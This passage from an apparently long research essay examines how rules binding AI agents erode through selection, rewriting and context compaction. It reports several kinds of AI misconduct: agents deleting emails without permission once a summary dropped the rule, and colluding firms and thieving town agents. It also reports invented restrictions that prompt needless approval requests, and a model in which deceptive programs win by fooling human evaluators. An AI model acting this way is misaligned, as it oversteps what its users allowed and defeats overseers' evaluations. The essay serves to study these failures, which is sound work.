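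This resilience leaves humans worse off whenever the rule is under pressure. With these thresholds, humans receive nothing if more than 15% of the farms are selfish, although ordinary recursive enforcers would have kept sharing and repelled an invasion of up to a third. The lower sharing threshold could be reduced to two thirds without affecting the proof. A higher threshold protects better against further mutation but stops the sharing sooner.

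### The simulated pragmatic farms

For the simulation with gpt-6-luna, Chassang had to express the idea in ordinary language. Farms cannot easily know what share of the others are pragmatic, so Chassang gave each one the average share of beer sent to humans in the previous round. If this was above 40%, a farm applied the recursive enforcers' trade rules in full. Below 40%, it required only that a partner send humans something. It sent humans at least half its beer when its partner had committed to sharing, and 30% otherwise. Unlike in the mathematical version, sharing did not fall to zero, because the earlier populations had not become purely selfish either.

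Over ten runs of 100 rounds, the pragmatic farms sent humans 33.0% of their beer, compared with 26.7% for the recursive enforcers. Humans received 4,334 units in total instead of 3,472, or 25% more (p ≈ 0.05). The pragmatic farms completed almost the same proportion of trades as the enforcers, so humans gained mainly from a larger share of each harvest. The advantage also appeared with other models.

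| Model | Recursive: beer sent to humans | Pragmatic: beer sent to humans |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| gpt-5-mini, any slot rewritten | 30.2% | 42.1% |
| gpt-5-mini, only filled slots rewritten | 26.0% | 39.9% |

Each gpt-5-mini figure comes from a single run, but the direction is the same in all four comparisons, whereas the recursive rule's advantage over first-order enforcement is less consistent. Sharing still declined over time. With gpt-6-luna, the pragmatic farms stayed ahead of both other kinds of enforcer throughout, but unlike in the mathematical model, full sharing did not return.

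The farms with the pragmatic rule may not have done better for the reason the theory gives. Their prompts included the average share sent to humans, and when they divided their beer, they learned whether their partner had committed to sharing. The other farms did not receive this information. Seeing it may have reminded the model about humans every round, even after the farm's own principles had weakened. Giving the same information to farms with the recursive constitution would show how much of the improvement comes from the pragmatic rule itself.

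### Whether a suspended rule is still a constraint

Pragmatic enforcers stop protecting humans when selfish farms are common, which is when humans need protection most. A promise to share only when sharing is safe can therefore seem empty. Chassang replies that a principle can still be meaningful when its application depends on survival, and that applying it this way may preserve it better than unconditional compliance that drives its followers out.

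The reply is persuasive if the alternative is extinction. When recursive enforcers lose more than a third of the population, they die out, and humans receive nothing for as long as the selfish farms last. Pragmatic enforcers can wait and recover. But if mutation is rare and there are 100 farms, unconditional enforcers would almost never need to recover, and a suspension clause would give up some sharing for very little extra security. The case for such a clause is strongest in small groups and where agents rewrite their rules often.

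The reply also assumes that agents can tell when to suspend the rule and when to resume it. In the mathematical model, the thresholds depend on how many farms are pragmatic, and this number does not fall when those farms stop sharing. The simulated farms instead rely on average sharing, which their own leniency can lower. Once the average is below 40%, they accept less committed partners and may send humans only 30% after those trades, which helps keep the average low. Selfish agents would also benefit from making compliance look rarer than it is, since that would persuade pragmatic agents to trade with them. A safer clause would rely on a measure that violators cannot easily distort and state in advance the conditions for restoring the full rule.

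Some rules are also unsafe to suspend. If agents suspend a rule against copying themselves to unauthorised servers, the copies they make may still be running after the rule is back in force. By contrast, farms that stop sending beer can start again, and humans lose only the beer they would have received in the meantime.

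## How rules change when agents copy and rewrite them

A group can lose a rule even when breaking it brings no advantage, because its members may fail to pass it on. Agents that work for many hours run this risk regularly because of a process programmers call compaction. When the record of a task grows too long for the underlying language model, the agent writes a summary, discards most of the record and continues from the summary. A rule in the discarded text lasts only if the summary repeats it.

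Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how many rules were missing from the summaries of agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without competing with one another. Three rules forbade the agents to copy the original program, use the internet or base their version on the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents had instructions to keep any constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the one before, so nothing restored a rule once it was dropped. The models differed widely, from 0.51 omitted rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of the increase may reflect which models wrote the most summaries.

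Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can usually reread its files to work out what it is building, but those files rarely record what the user has forbidden.

Losing a rule can change what an agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

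### Selection and transmission

The Price equation given above also describes losses like these. Besides its selection term, it has a transmission term for any change to a trait when agents copy, summarise or rewrite it. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes.

Suppose again that the trait is whether an agent keeps a rule, and that in each generation 2% of keepers' successors lose the rule and 0.1% of breakers' successors recover it. If both types have the same fitness, the selection term is zero. A population that starts with only keepers still falls to half keepers after about 35 generations and eventually settles at about 5%. In the table of generations above, where keepers had a 10% disadvantage but always passed the rule on, a population that started with 99% keepers took 44 generations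 to reach half.

Now suppose both forces act at once. Keepers leave 1.8 successors each and breakers leave 2, and successors lose and recover the rule at the same rates as before. The table gives the change in the keepers' share over one generation, in percentage points.

| Keepers' share | Change from selection | Change from transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| 90% | −1.0 | −1.8 |
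| 50% | −2.6 | −0.9 |

Errors in copying or rewriting a rule do the most damage when nearly all agents follow it, which is when selection against the rule is weakest. These errors also produce the rule-breakers that selection then favours.

Enforcement can make the selection term positive. If breakers leave 1.8 successors and keepers leave 2, selection and transmission cancel out when about 80% of agents keep the rule. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes such an equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. But if more than 10% of keepers' successors lost the rule in each generation, the rule would disappear despite this level of enforcement.

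### Why rewriting tends to weaken a rule

The example assumes that agents lose the rule 20 times as easily as they recover it. The ratio is invented, but weakening a rule is probably easier than restoring it. The farms in Chassang's economy began with the principle "Return at least 50% of the beer produced to humans." Changing "at least" to "up to" weakens it, as does changing "produced" to "left over" or adding "when growth allows". Reversing such a change is harder because the weaker sentence no longer contains the information needed. An agent that inherits "share some beer with humans" cannot tell whether the original figure was 20% or 50%.

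The promises in the farms' constitutions became diluted this way. Each constitution was also the farm's only memory, so promises to humans had to share limited space with advice about seeds, and the model could merge principles if it judged that nothing would be lost. Chassang compares the result to companies that have long made decisions based on profit but still mention the public interest in their charters. The language model might occasionally restore a commitment unprompted, because its training data includes discussions of charity and business ethics.

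Much of the decline may come from random rewriting rather than selection. In each round, the model had a 2.5% chance of replacing any given principle from scratch. If each replacement of the sharing principle had ended that farm's sharing for good, and selection had no effect, the farms would have sent humans about 18% of their beer over the 100 rounds. The altruists sent 13.9%. This comparison is rough because some replacements probably mentioned humans again, while the other revisions weakened principles further. A control in which farms won new plots at random would show how much of the decline came from selection.

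Language models can also change a text in a consistent direction when they rewrite it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that the texts tended to drift towards particular end states. Random errors in different agents might partly cancel out, but agents that run on the same model are likely to share its biases. A whole group could then weaken a rule in the same way, and comparing the members' versions would not reveal the change.

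Some errors make an agent stricter. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared summaries by two small models with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. At least 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained an invented restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. An invented restriction does not restore a lost rule, so an agent might start asking for needless approval to publish a report and still delete emails without permission.

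Precise wording can reduce such errors. When Chu replaced a vague instruction that some actions needed approval with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they really needed about as often as before.

### Programs that design their successors

An AI system that designs its own successor could change far more than one sentence at a time. Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* represents this process as a tree of programs, with branches from each program to the successors it might design. The program's code determines how likely each successor is. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans choose to give its successors. No path in the tree leads back to an earlier program, whereas DNA mutations can be reversed.

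Fitness need not rise in this model, because humans can choose only among the programs that exist. If every program has only one possible successor, which is slightly less fit, fitness falls in every generation however well humans judge it.

A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the descendants' mean fitness in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After five generations, A has 3 living descendants and B has 16. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over even though A did better at first.

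A program may follow an agreed constraint itself but design successors that break it. Inspectors who tested only the current program would miss this, so they would also need to examine the successors it proposes.

Reliable inheritance can also matter more than immediate success. A type that leaves 2 successors, of which 40% fail, multiplies by 1.2 per generation. A type that leaves 1.5 successors, of which only 10% fail, multiplies by 1.35 and eventually outnumbers the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments that confirmed it in viruses. By analogy, a modest rule that still works after small edits may outlast a stricter one that a small edit can break.

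Fitness rises to its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition that Harris calls *locking*. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can produce only further locked copies. This lets a good design survive even if most of its successors are worse. Suppose 1% of every program's successors are locked copies. If a program has a fitness of 2 and its other successors all have a fitness of 1, its locked copies double every generation and outnumber all the others by the eighth.

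Locking agents so that they are copied exactly makes the transmission term of the Price equation zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. The agents that earn the most computing power still spread, whether or not they keep the rule. For example, if locked rule-keepers have a fitness of 1.8 and locked rule-breakers have a fitness of 2, the rule-breakers still take over. High average fitness does not guarantee safety either, since one rare, catastrophic program could do enormous harm even if nearly all the others performed well.

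### When evaluators can be deceived

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned through real capability and the other by deceiving human evaluators. The two traits vary independently, and neither makes it harder to pass on the other. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, selection maximises both. For example, if capability can earn at most 10 and deception at most 3, only a program that is both highly capable and highly deceptive can reach the maximum fitness of 13. An equally capable but honest program has a fitness of 10. If one program in a thousand is deceptive at first and the rest are equally capable but honest, the deceptive ones become the majority after 27 generations.

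The result depends on deception bringing a net benefit. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and denied them computing power, selection would favour honesty. Harris proposes relying less on human judgment and awarding computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, but Harris acknowledges that they might still exploit flaws in the task.

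Choosing agents by objective criteria may help against flattery and deception, but it does little for an agreed constraint unless the task measures compliance. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to pass automated tests. The agents scored about the same whether they summarised often or rarely, although frequent summaries lost more of the rules against cheating. Choosing agents by those scores would not have protected the rules, and would have favoured cheating wherever it raised a score. Objective criteria work better for a rule with a countable result, such as the amount of beer that reaches humans.

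Harris also acknowledges that programs in the model cannot communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. They also do not adapt their designs to what other programs or humans do. Most of the enforcement described above depends on agents responding to one another, so the model shows how a line of programs can lose a rule, but not whether other programs could prevent that loss.

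### Keeping an exact copy

Computers can preserve text far more reliably than agents that keep rewriting it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI will make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer without losing any information.

The simplest method is to store several copies and follow the majority wherever they differ. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in 100 million with five. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability with less storage. Computers can check calculations similarly, by repeating each step on different hardware.

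These figures assume independent errors, but an earthquake that destroys a data centre would damage every copy in it. Forethought therefore recommends storing copies in many distant places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could remove them all.

The main danger to an agreed constraint is that agents will deliberately change it. Majority voting restores whatever most of the copies contain, so if agents edited most of them, it would overwrite the few that still held the original rule. To prevent this, the group would need a reference copy that its members can read but not edit.

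Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. The methods they studied retained only 17% of users' side constraints on average, but retention rose above 90% when they kept the constraints in a separate list and attached it to each summary. Chassang's farms could likewise keep the sharing principle outside the ten slots that the model revises. This would prevent dilution, but every farm would need the same protection, because farms without it could drop the rule and outgrow the rest.

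### Whether the same words keep the same effect

An agent can break a constraint even when its context states the constraint correctly. Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox experiment with the constraint restated immediately after the summary. The agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents with accumulated memories behaved in risky ways in a significant portion of scenarios, even when explicit safety instructions came before the memories. Telling the agents that the memories were only for reference, together with giving them task-specific warnings, reduced the risky behaviour.

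A rule can also lose its effect because the world changes. Suppose AI companies have promised to test each system before release, and one of them later starts updating its system every hour. If it decides that hourly updates are not releases, it may never test again, even though the wording of the promise has not changed.

Forethought acknowledges that error correction protects against faulty storage and processing, but not against changes that arise when an AI system correctly processes new information. The effect of a goal may also change if the concepts it depends on shift in meaning.

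As a remedy, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution store an AI system that can interpret the rule. This system would have discussed the rule and many difficult cases with the people who wrote it. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start fresh copies of the system and describe the dilemma differently to each. If their judgments differed for no good reason, the institution would know that the answer depended on how it had asked the question.

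This is better than relying on the text alone, but the stored system still has to learn about the new world before it can judge it. For example, it would need to know what hourly updates do before deciding whether they count as releases, and whoever explained this could influence its answer. Forethought also asks how anyone could distinguish drift from an appropriate response to new facts. Parties to an agreed constraint could reduce the problem by recording the rule's purpose and some worked examples. They could also agree on who decides unclear cases, so that no party can quietly exempt itself.

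Forethought suggests resetting working agents to a tested state before they can drift far, but a reset agent also loses much of what it has learned. A dominant institution could accept that loss, whereas a company with rivals might reset its agents less often to keep up. Selection can therefore also act against a rule requiring frequent resets, because the rule puts companies that follow it at a disadvantage.

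### Excuses that spread between agents

An agent can adopt another agent's excuse for ignoring a rule without changing its own constitution. It might accept that the rule does not apply to small jobs, or that nobody else follows it any more. Chassang compares such ideas to Richard Dawkins's *memes*, pieces of culture that spread from mind to mind much as genes spread through reproduction, and thinks they played a part in the Hugging Face attack mentioned above.

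Suppose each agent that accepts an excuse persuades another agent every five rounds on average while most agents have not yet heard it. An excuse that starts with 1% of agents would reach half of them in about 23 rounds, even if no agent gained resources or made copies. If accepting the excuse reduced an agent's growth by 5% per round, it would still spread, but more slowly. If supervisors instead corrected 5% of the affected agents each round, the excuse would level off at about 75% of the population. They would have to correct more than 20% each round to eliminate it.

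The Price equation can describe the spread of an excuse among agents in two ways. If we count agents, the spread appears in the transmission term, because existing agents have changed their behaviour. It is selection among ideas if we count copies of the excuse instead. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that using the equation requires choosing the entity on which selection acts. An excuse can therefore have high fitness even if the agents that accept it do not.

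In Chu's main tests on new tasks, 21 of 42 summaries with a false permission followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything, such as a comment that a certain kind of change did not need approval. The agent then recorded the permission in its own notes, where its successor could mistake it for a fact. In one comparison, replacing the false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later test, the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

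Copying the founding rules exactly would not stop this process, because the excuse can be stored in an agent's memory or in a shared file. Chassang recommends that once people detect serious misconduct, they trace the files the agent created or used and block other agents from accessing them. To do this, inspectors would need records of what each agent had read as well as lineage records, since the excuse passes between unrelated agents.

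## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers have built several populations of language-model agents. In some, like Chassang's farms, successful agents leave more copies than others, so selection acts on them. In the rest, agents may die or be removed but leave no copies, and any change in an agent's behaviour comes from its observations, memory or instructions. A rule can fail in either kind of experiment, but only those with unequal copying can show that selection was the cause.

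### Copying the most successful agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment with real selection. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource and met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice as many. The agents therefore faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma. No pair met twice, so agents could not repay one another directly. But each donor saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

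After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models that are now long out of date. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations, which means agents were giving more. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it fell in all five runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did little better, because average wealth crashed in several runs that had looked promising.

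The Claude agents became more cooperative in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold will end up in mutual defection. That would fit the basins of attraction in the farm economy, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

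In another version, donors could give up some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents became richer on average, while Gemini's became poorer. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude's in 0.06%, or a handful of times across all five runs. The punishment itself can therefore explain little of Claude's improvement, which must have come from the threat of it or from chance.

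It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the rise in giving. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. In terms of the Price equation, transmission may have contributed as much as selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they would need another experiment to separate the two.

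*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes the necessary control. Each population had 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

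In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced, with no fine for wrong answers. At first, the average agent in this market lost about 209 units per round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. The control used no money, and the researchers replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times.

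| | Accuracy market | Token market | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but selection may not explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control, where selection could not act. The control's rise could be chance (p = 0.117), or the model may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Selection still seems to have helped, because the accuracy market ended significantly above the control. The accuracy market also replaced fewer agents per round than the control did, so any such tendency had less opportunity to raise accuracy there.

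If this tendency was real, selection in the token market had to overcome it. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because agents that worked through a problem used more tokens and were more often right (the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82). Late prompts included "Silence is mandatory" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

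The agents could not have planned this, because the researchers never told them the payment rules or their results. In the donor game, by contrast, agents knew that the best-performing half would survive. The token market therefore shows that selection can remove a useful behaviour even if no agent is trying to gain an advantage. An agreed constraint could disappear the same way. If agents that ask a human before acting also use more tokens, a market that rewards low prices will favour agents that don't ask, even if no customer wants that. But the agents in the token market had no rule about accuracy to lose, because the founding prompt told them only to submit a numeric answer.

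### Agents that learn from experience

An agent can also abandon a behaviour because of its own past results, without any copying. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment Tipping Process* by adding a record of past choices and rewards to each agent's prompt. The models' weights did not change during the tests.

In the first test, agents could solve mathematics problems directly or pay more to use a coding tool, which was more reliable on hard problems. Han and colleagues had trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool. The version trained with rewards for correct answers and tool use initially used it on 57% of hard problems. After experience with easy problems, which rarely required the tool, it used the tool on only 17% of the hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. The model without this training also used the tool less, but its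 accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%.

Hendrycks expects companies to relax their checks in much the same way, but the agents here were not responding to a real advantage. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5.0 units, and working with the tool used 0.5 units more than working without it, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If it did, selection on total reward would have favoured the agents that kept using it. Learning and selection can therefore push a behaviour in opposite directions.

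The second test used groups of eight agents running on Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, agents decided whether to collude, then saw what everyone had done and earned. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if the number of colluders reached a threshold and shrank by 20% if it didn't. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital, on average, if the group was more likely than not to reach the threshold.

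When success required four colluders, 77% of the untrained agents colluded. Han and colleagues also used two methods to train agents not to collude, and the rates for those agents were 57% and 36%. Collusion then increased over the rounds when the threshold was two or four. In one game with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero.

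This resembles selection by imitation, because agents could see which choice had earned more. But they also reasoned about what the others would do next, and one successful round changed all their expectations at once. A norm can therefore collapse much faster than the replicator equation predicts. The same process can restore the norm if early violations fail, so enforcers' responses to the first few may be especially important.

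Training worked better in the third test. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with one side instructed to push it up and the other to push it down. Agents trained to keep to their side mostly did so throughout. Those running on the untrained Qwen3-4B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that did not help their side. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, which fits the first two tests better than the third.

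*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of change in one simulation, where agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. Simple programmed agents sometimes copy the strategy of a peer with a higher payoff, so selection acts on their strategies. The language-model agents instead read about how their peers have fared and decide for themselves what to do. Gupta and colleagues note that these agents' behaviour therefore also depends on the model's existing tendencies and the wording of the prompt. If these agents become more selfish, that alone is not evidence of selection.

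### Selecting the rules instead of the agents

Researchers can also apply selection to the text of the rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this with six agents running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents belonged to two teams that had to collect materials for building projects, and they could talk, attack or steal. After every tenth turn, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, so at most two remained after 40 turns.

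Kumar and colleagues scored each society's stability as half its productivity plus 0.3 times its survival rate minus 0.2 times its level of conflict. Since at most two of the six agents can survive, the highest possible score is 0.6. The table shows the averages over ten runs with each set of rules.

| Rules | Stability score | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard resources | 0.000 | 26% | 100% |
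| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Evolved rules | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

A language model produced the evolved rules by repeatedly revising sets of rules, in a search that favoured the highest-scoring sets. The winning set had seven rules in order of priority. The first was to deposit any needed resource immediately, and another was to announce a find only if it included at least two resources. Agents with these rules spent 0.9% of their actions on communication and other social acts, compared with 62% for agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest.

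The score's name is misleading here because agents could not change or drop a rule during a run, so the score does not measure how long a rule would last. The three better sets of rules had the same survival rate and differed mainly in productivity. The vague principles fully worked as a prohibition, since agents that followed them never attacked or stole, but they scored poorly because the agents spent so much time talking. The rules by Claude Opus 4.5 allowed attacks when necessary for survival, and some agents did attack. For an agreed constraint, that exception may matter more than the difference in productivity.

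The search also favoured whatever made the whole society score well. This resembles competition between groups, which can preserve rules that disadvantage individuals. In a market, selection would also act on individual agents, and an agent that broke the rules might do better than the others.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with rules that the agents wrote themselves. All 180 runs used the same model and had six agents each. In the deliberation condition, the agents started without rules and could propose amendments every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. Evolved rules scored 0.139 higher than deliberation in a building game like the one above and 0.096 higher in a public goods game. In a trading game, neither method did significantly better than having no rules.

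In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The simulation multiplied the pool by a fixed number and divided it equally among the surviving agents. Niranjani and colleagues evolved the rules with a multiplier of 1.5 and then tested the same rules with lower multipliers. The table gives the average stability score over ten runs.

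| Multiplier | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution loses a quarter of its value, so this requirement went from being the most helpful rule to the most harmful. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and write suitable rules. Founding rules that nobody can amend may therefore become harmful when conditions change, but agents that can amend them can also remove a rule that protects outsiders.

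The evolved rules also required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed too little. According to Niranjani and colleagues, none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed punishment. The paper's examples of deliberated rules do include a 5% penalty for low contributions, but such rules relied on voluntary compliance. The researchers think self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The agents may also have avoided punishment because the simulation removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so an agent that spent tokens to punish others moved closer to elimination. Having agents vote on a punishment rule would show whether they reject the idea or don't think of it.

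### Stating a rule and enforcing it

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a ban that protects outsiders. Two firms run by language models each decided how much of two goods to produce. They could raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one good. Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. Each condition had 90 runs.

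One group of firms had no rule against collusion, and a second had a ban on it written into its prompts. For the third, a program monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Stated ban | Enforced ban |
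|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The stated ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion adds 200 to a firm's profit and the program penalises it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 400.

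The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total, so the firms did not simply learn to obey. It checked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, the same signs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to rate collusion. A firm that learned to exploit customers in some other way would not have been fined or rated as collusive.

The experiment did not include selection, since no firm grew, died out or left successors. It also avoided the second-order free-rider problem, because the enforcer was a program that lost nothing by punishing. The firms never agreed to the ban, and those under enforcement earned 16% less in total than those with no rule. If investors could move their money to markets without such a program, selection would act against the enforced rule, even though the rule succeeds within its own market.

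### Mixed populations

In most of these experiments, all the agents ran on the same model, but real groups will be mixed. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes simulated towns that ran for about two weeks. Every town had ten agents and the same set of roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, though agents were able to do these things. Agents had to earn energy to survive and could pass new rules with 70% approval.

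| Model running the agents | Crimes | What happened to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Collapsed after about 4 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising after 15 days |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed far more crimes than Grok's, but both groups averaged about 46 per day. GPT-5-mini's record is also less impressive given that its agents did too little to stay alive.

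Emergence AI reports that agents running on Claude committed no crimes when they lived only with one another, but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. Claude's agents might instead have been retaliating, or stealing because others had taken what they needed. The company does not give the number of crimes they committed, which makes these explanations harder to compare. One could test them by adding a few programmed thieves to a Claude town and varying whether the thieves steal from Claude's agents or only from one another.

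The evidence is limited. Emergence AI ran each town "several times" and reports that the general pattern was consistent, but its figures come from one run of each, and it makes no causal claims about the models. The mixed town suggests that a model that behaves well among its own copies may not do so among other models. It cannot show whether law-abiding agents would be outcompeted, because agents that died left no successors and the survivors did not multiply.

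### Testing for selection against an agreed rule

Even the Claude town may not show agents upholding an agreement. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose three tests of whether a group has a norm. Its members must come to behave more alike. This convergence must depend, at least at first, on their ability to reward or punish one another. Separate groups in similar conditions must also be able to settle on different behaviour.

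The Claude agents might have avoided theft because of their training, regardless of the town's rules. Removing the prohibition and its penalties would help to show whether they did. If crime stayed at zero, the town would be evidence about Claude's training, not about how well agreements hold. When Gupta and colleagues made a similar change by switching off punishment for their programmed agents, cooperation faded.

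To test whether selection acts against an agreed constraint, an experiment must start with a shared rule, copy some agents more than others, and include a comparison condition in which copying does not depend on success. No experiment in this section does all three.

| Experiment | Shared rule at the start | Successful agents leave more copies | Control without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chassang's farms | Yes | Yes | No |
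| Donor game | No | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic markets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collusion among eight agents | Only a trained tendency | No | Not applicable |
| Building game with evolved rules | Yes, imposed | No | Not applicable |
| Two-firm market with a ban | Yes, imposed | No | Not applicable |
| Simulated towns | Yes, imposed | No | Not applicable |

The simplest way to fill the gap would be to combine Chassang's design with the arithmetic markets. Every founding prompt could include the rule "check each calculation before you answer", which takes extra tokens to follow. If the rule disappeared faster in the token market than in the control, selection would be responsible for the difference. Researchers could then add a rule against dealing with agents that don't check, and see whether the checking rule disappears more slowly.

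Researchers would need more than ten runs to detect an effect of selection unless selection was very strong, as it was in the token market. Suppose 20 agents die and are replaced one at a time, and agents that keep the rule leave 90% as many successors as agents that break it. A single rule-breaker's line then takes over about 11% of the time, compared with 5% if breaking the rule brings no advantage. Researchers would need nearly 300 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If half of the agents broke the rule from the start, rule-breakers would take over 74% of the time with the advantage and 50% without it, and about 60 runs of each kind would be enough. A run of the donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $10, so an experiment of this size should be affordable.

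## Safety pledges among rival AI developers

Companies that build AI agents also make promises to one another and to the public. Selection can act on these promises too, because companies imitate rivals whose strategies seem successful.

### Racing to build the first AI

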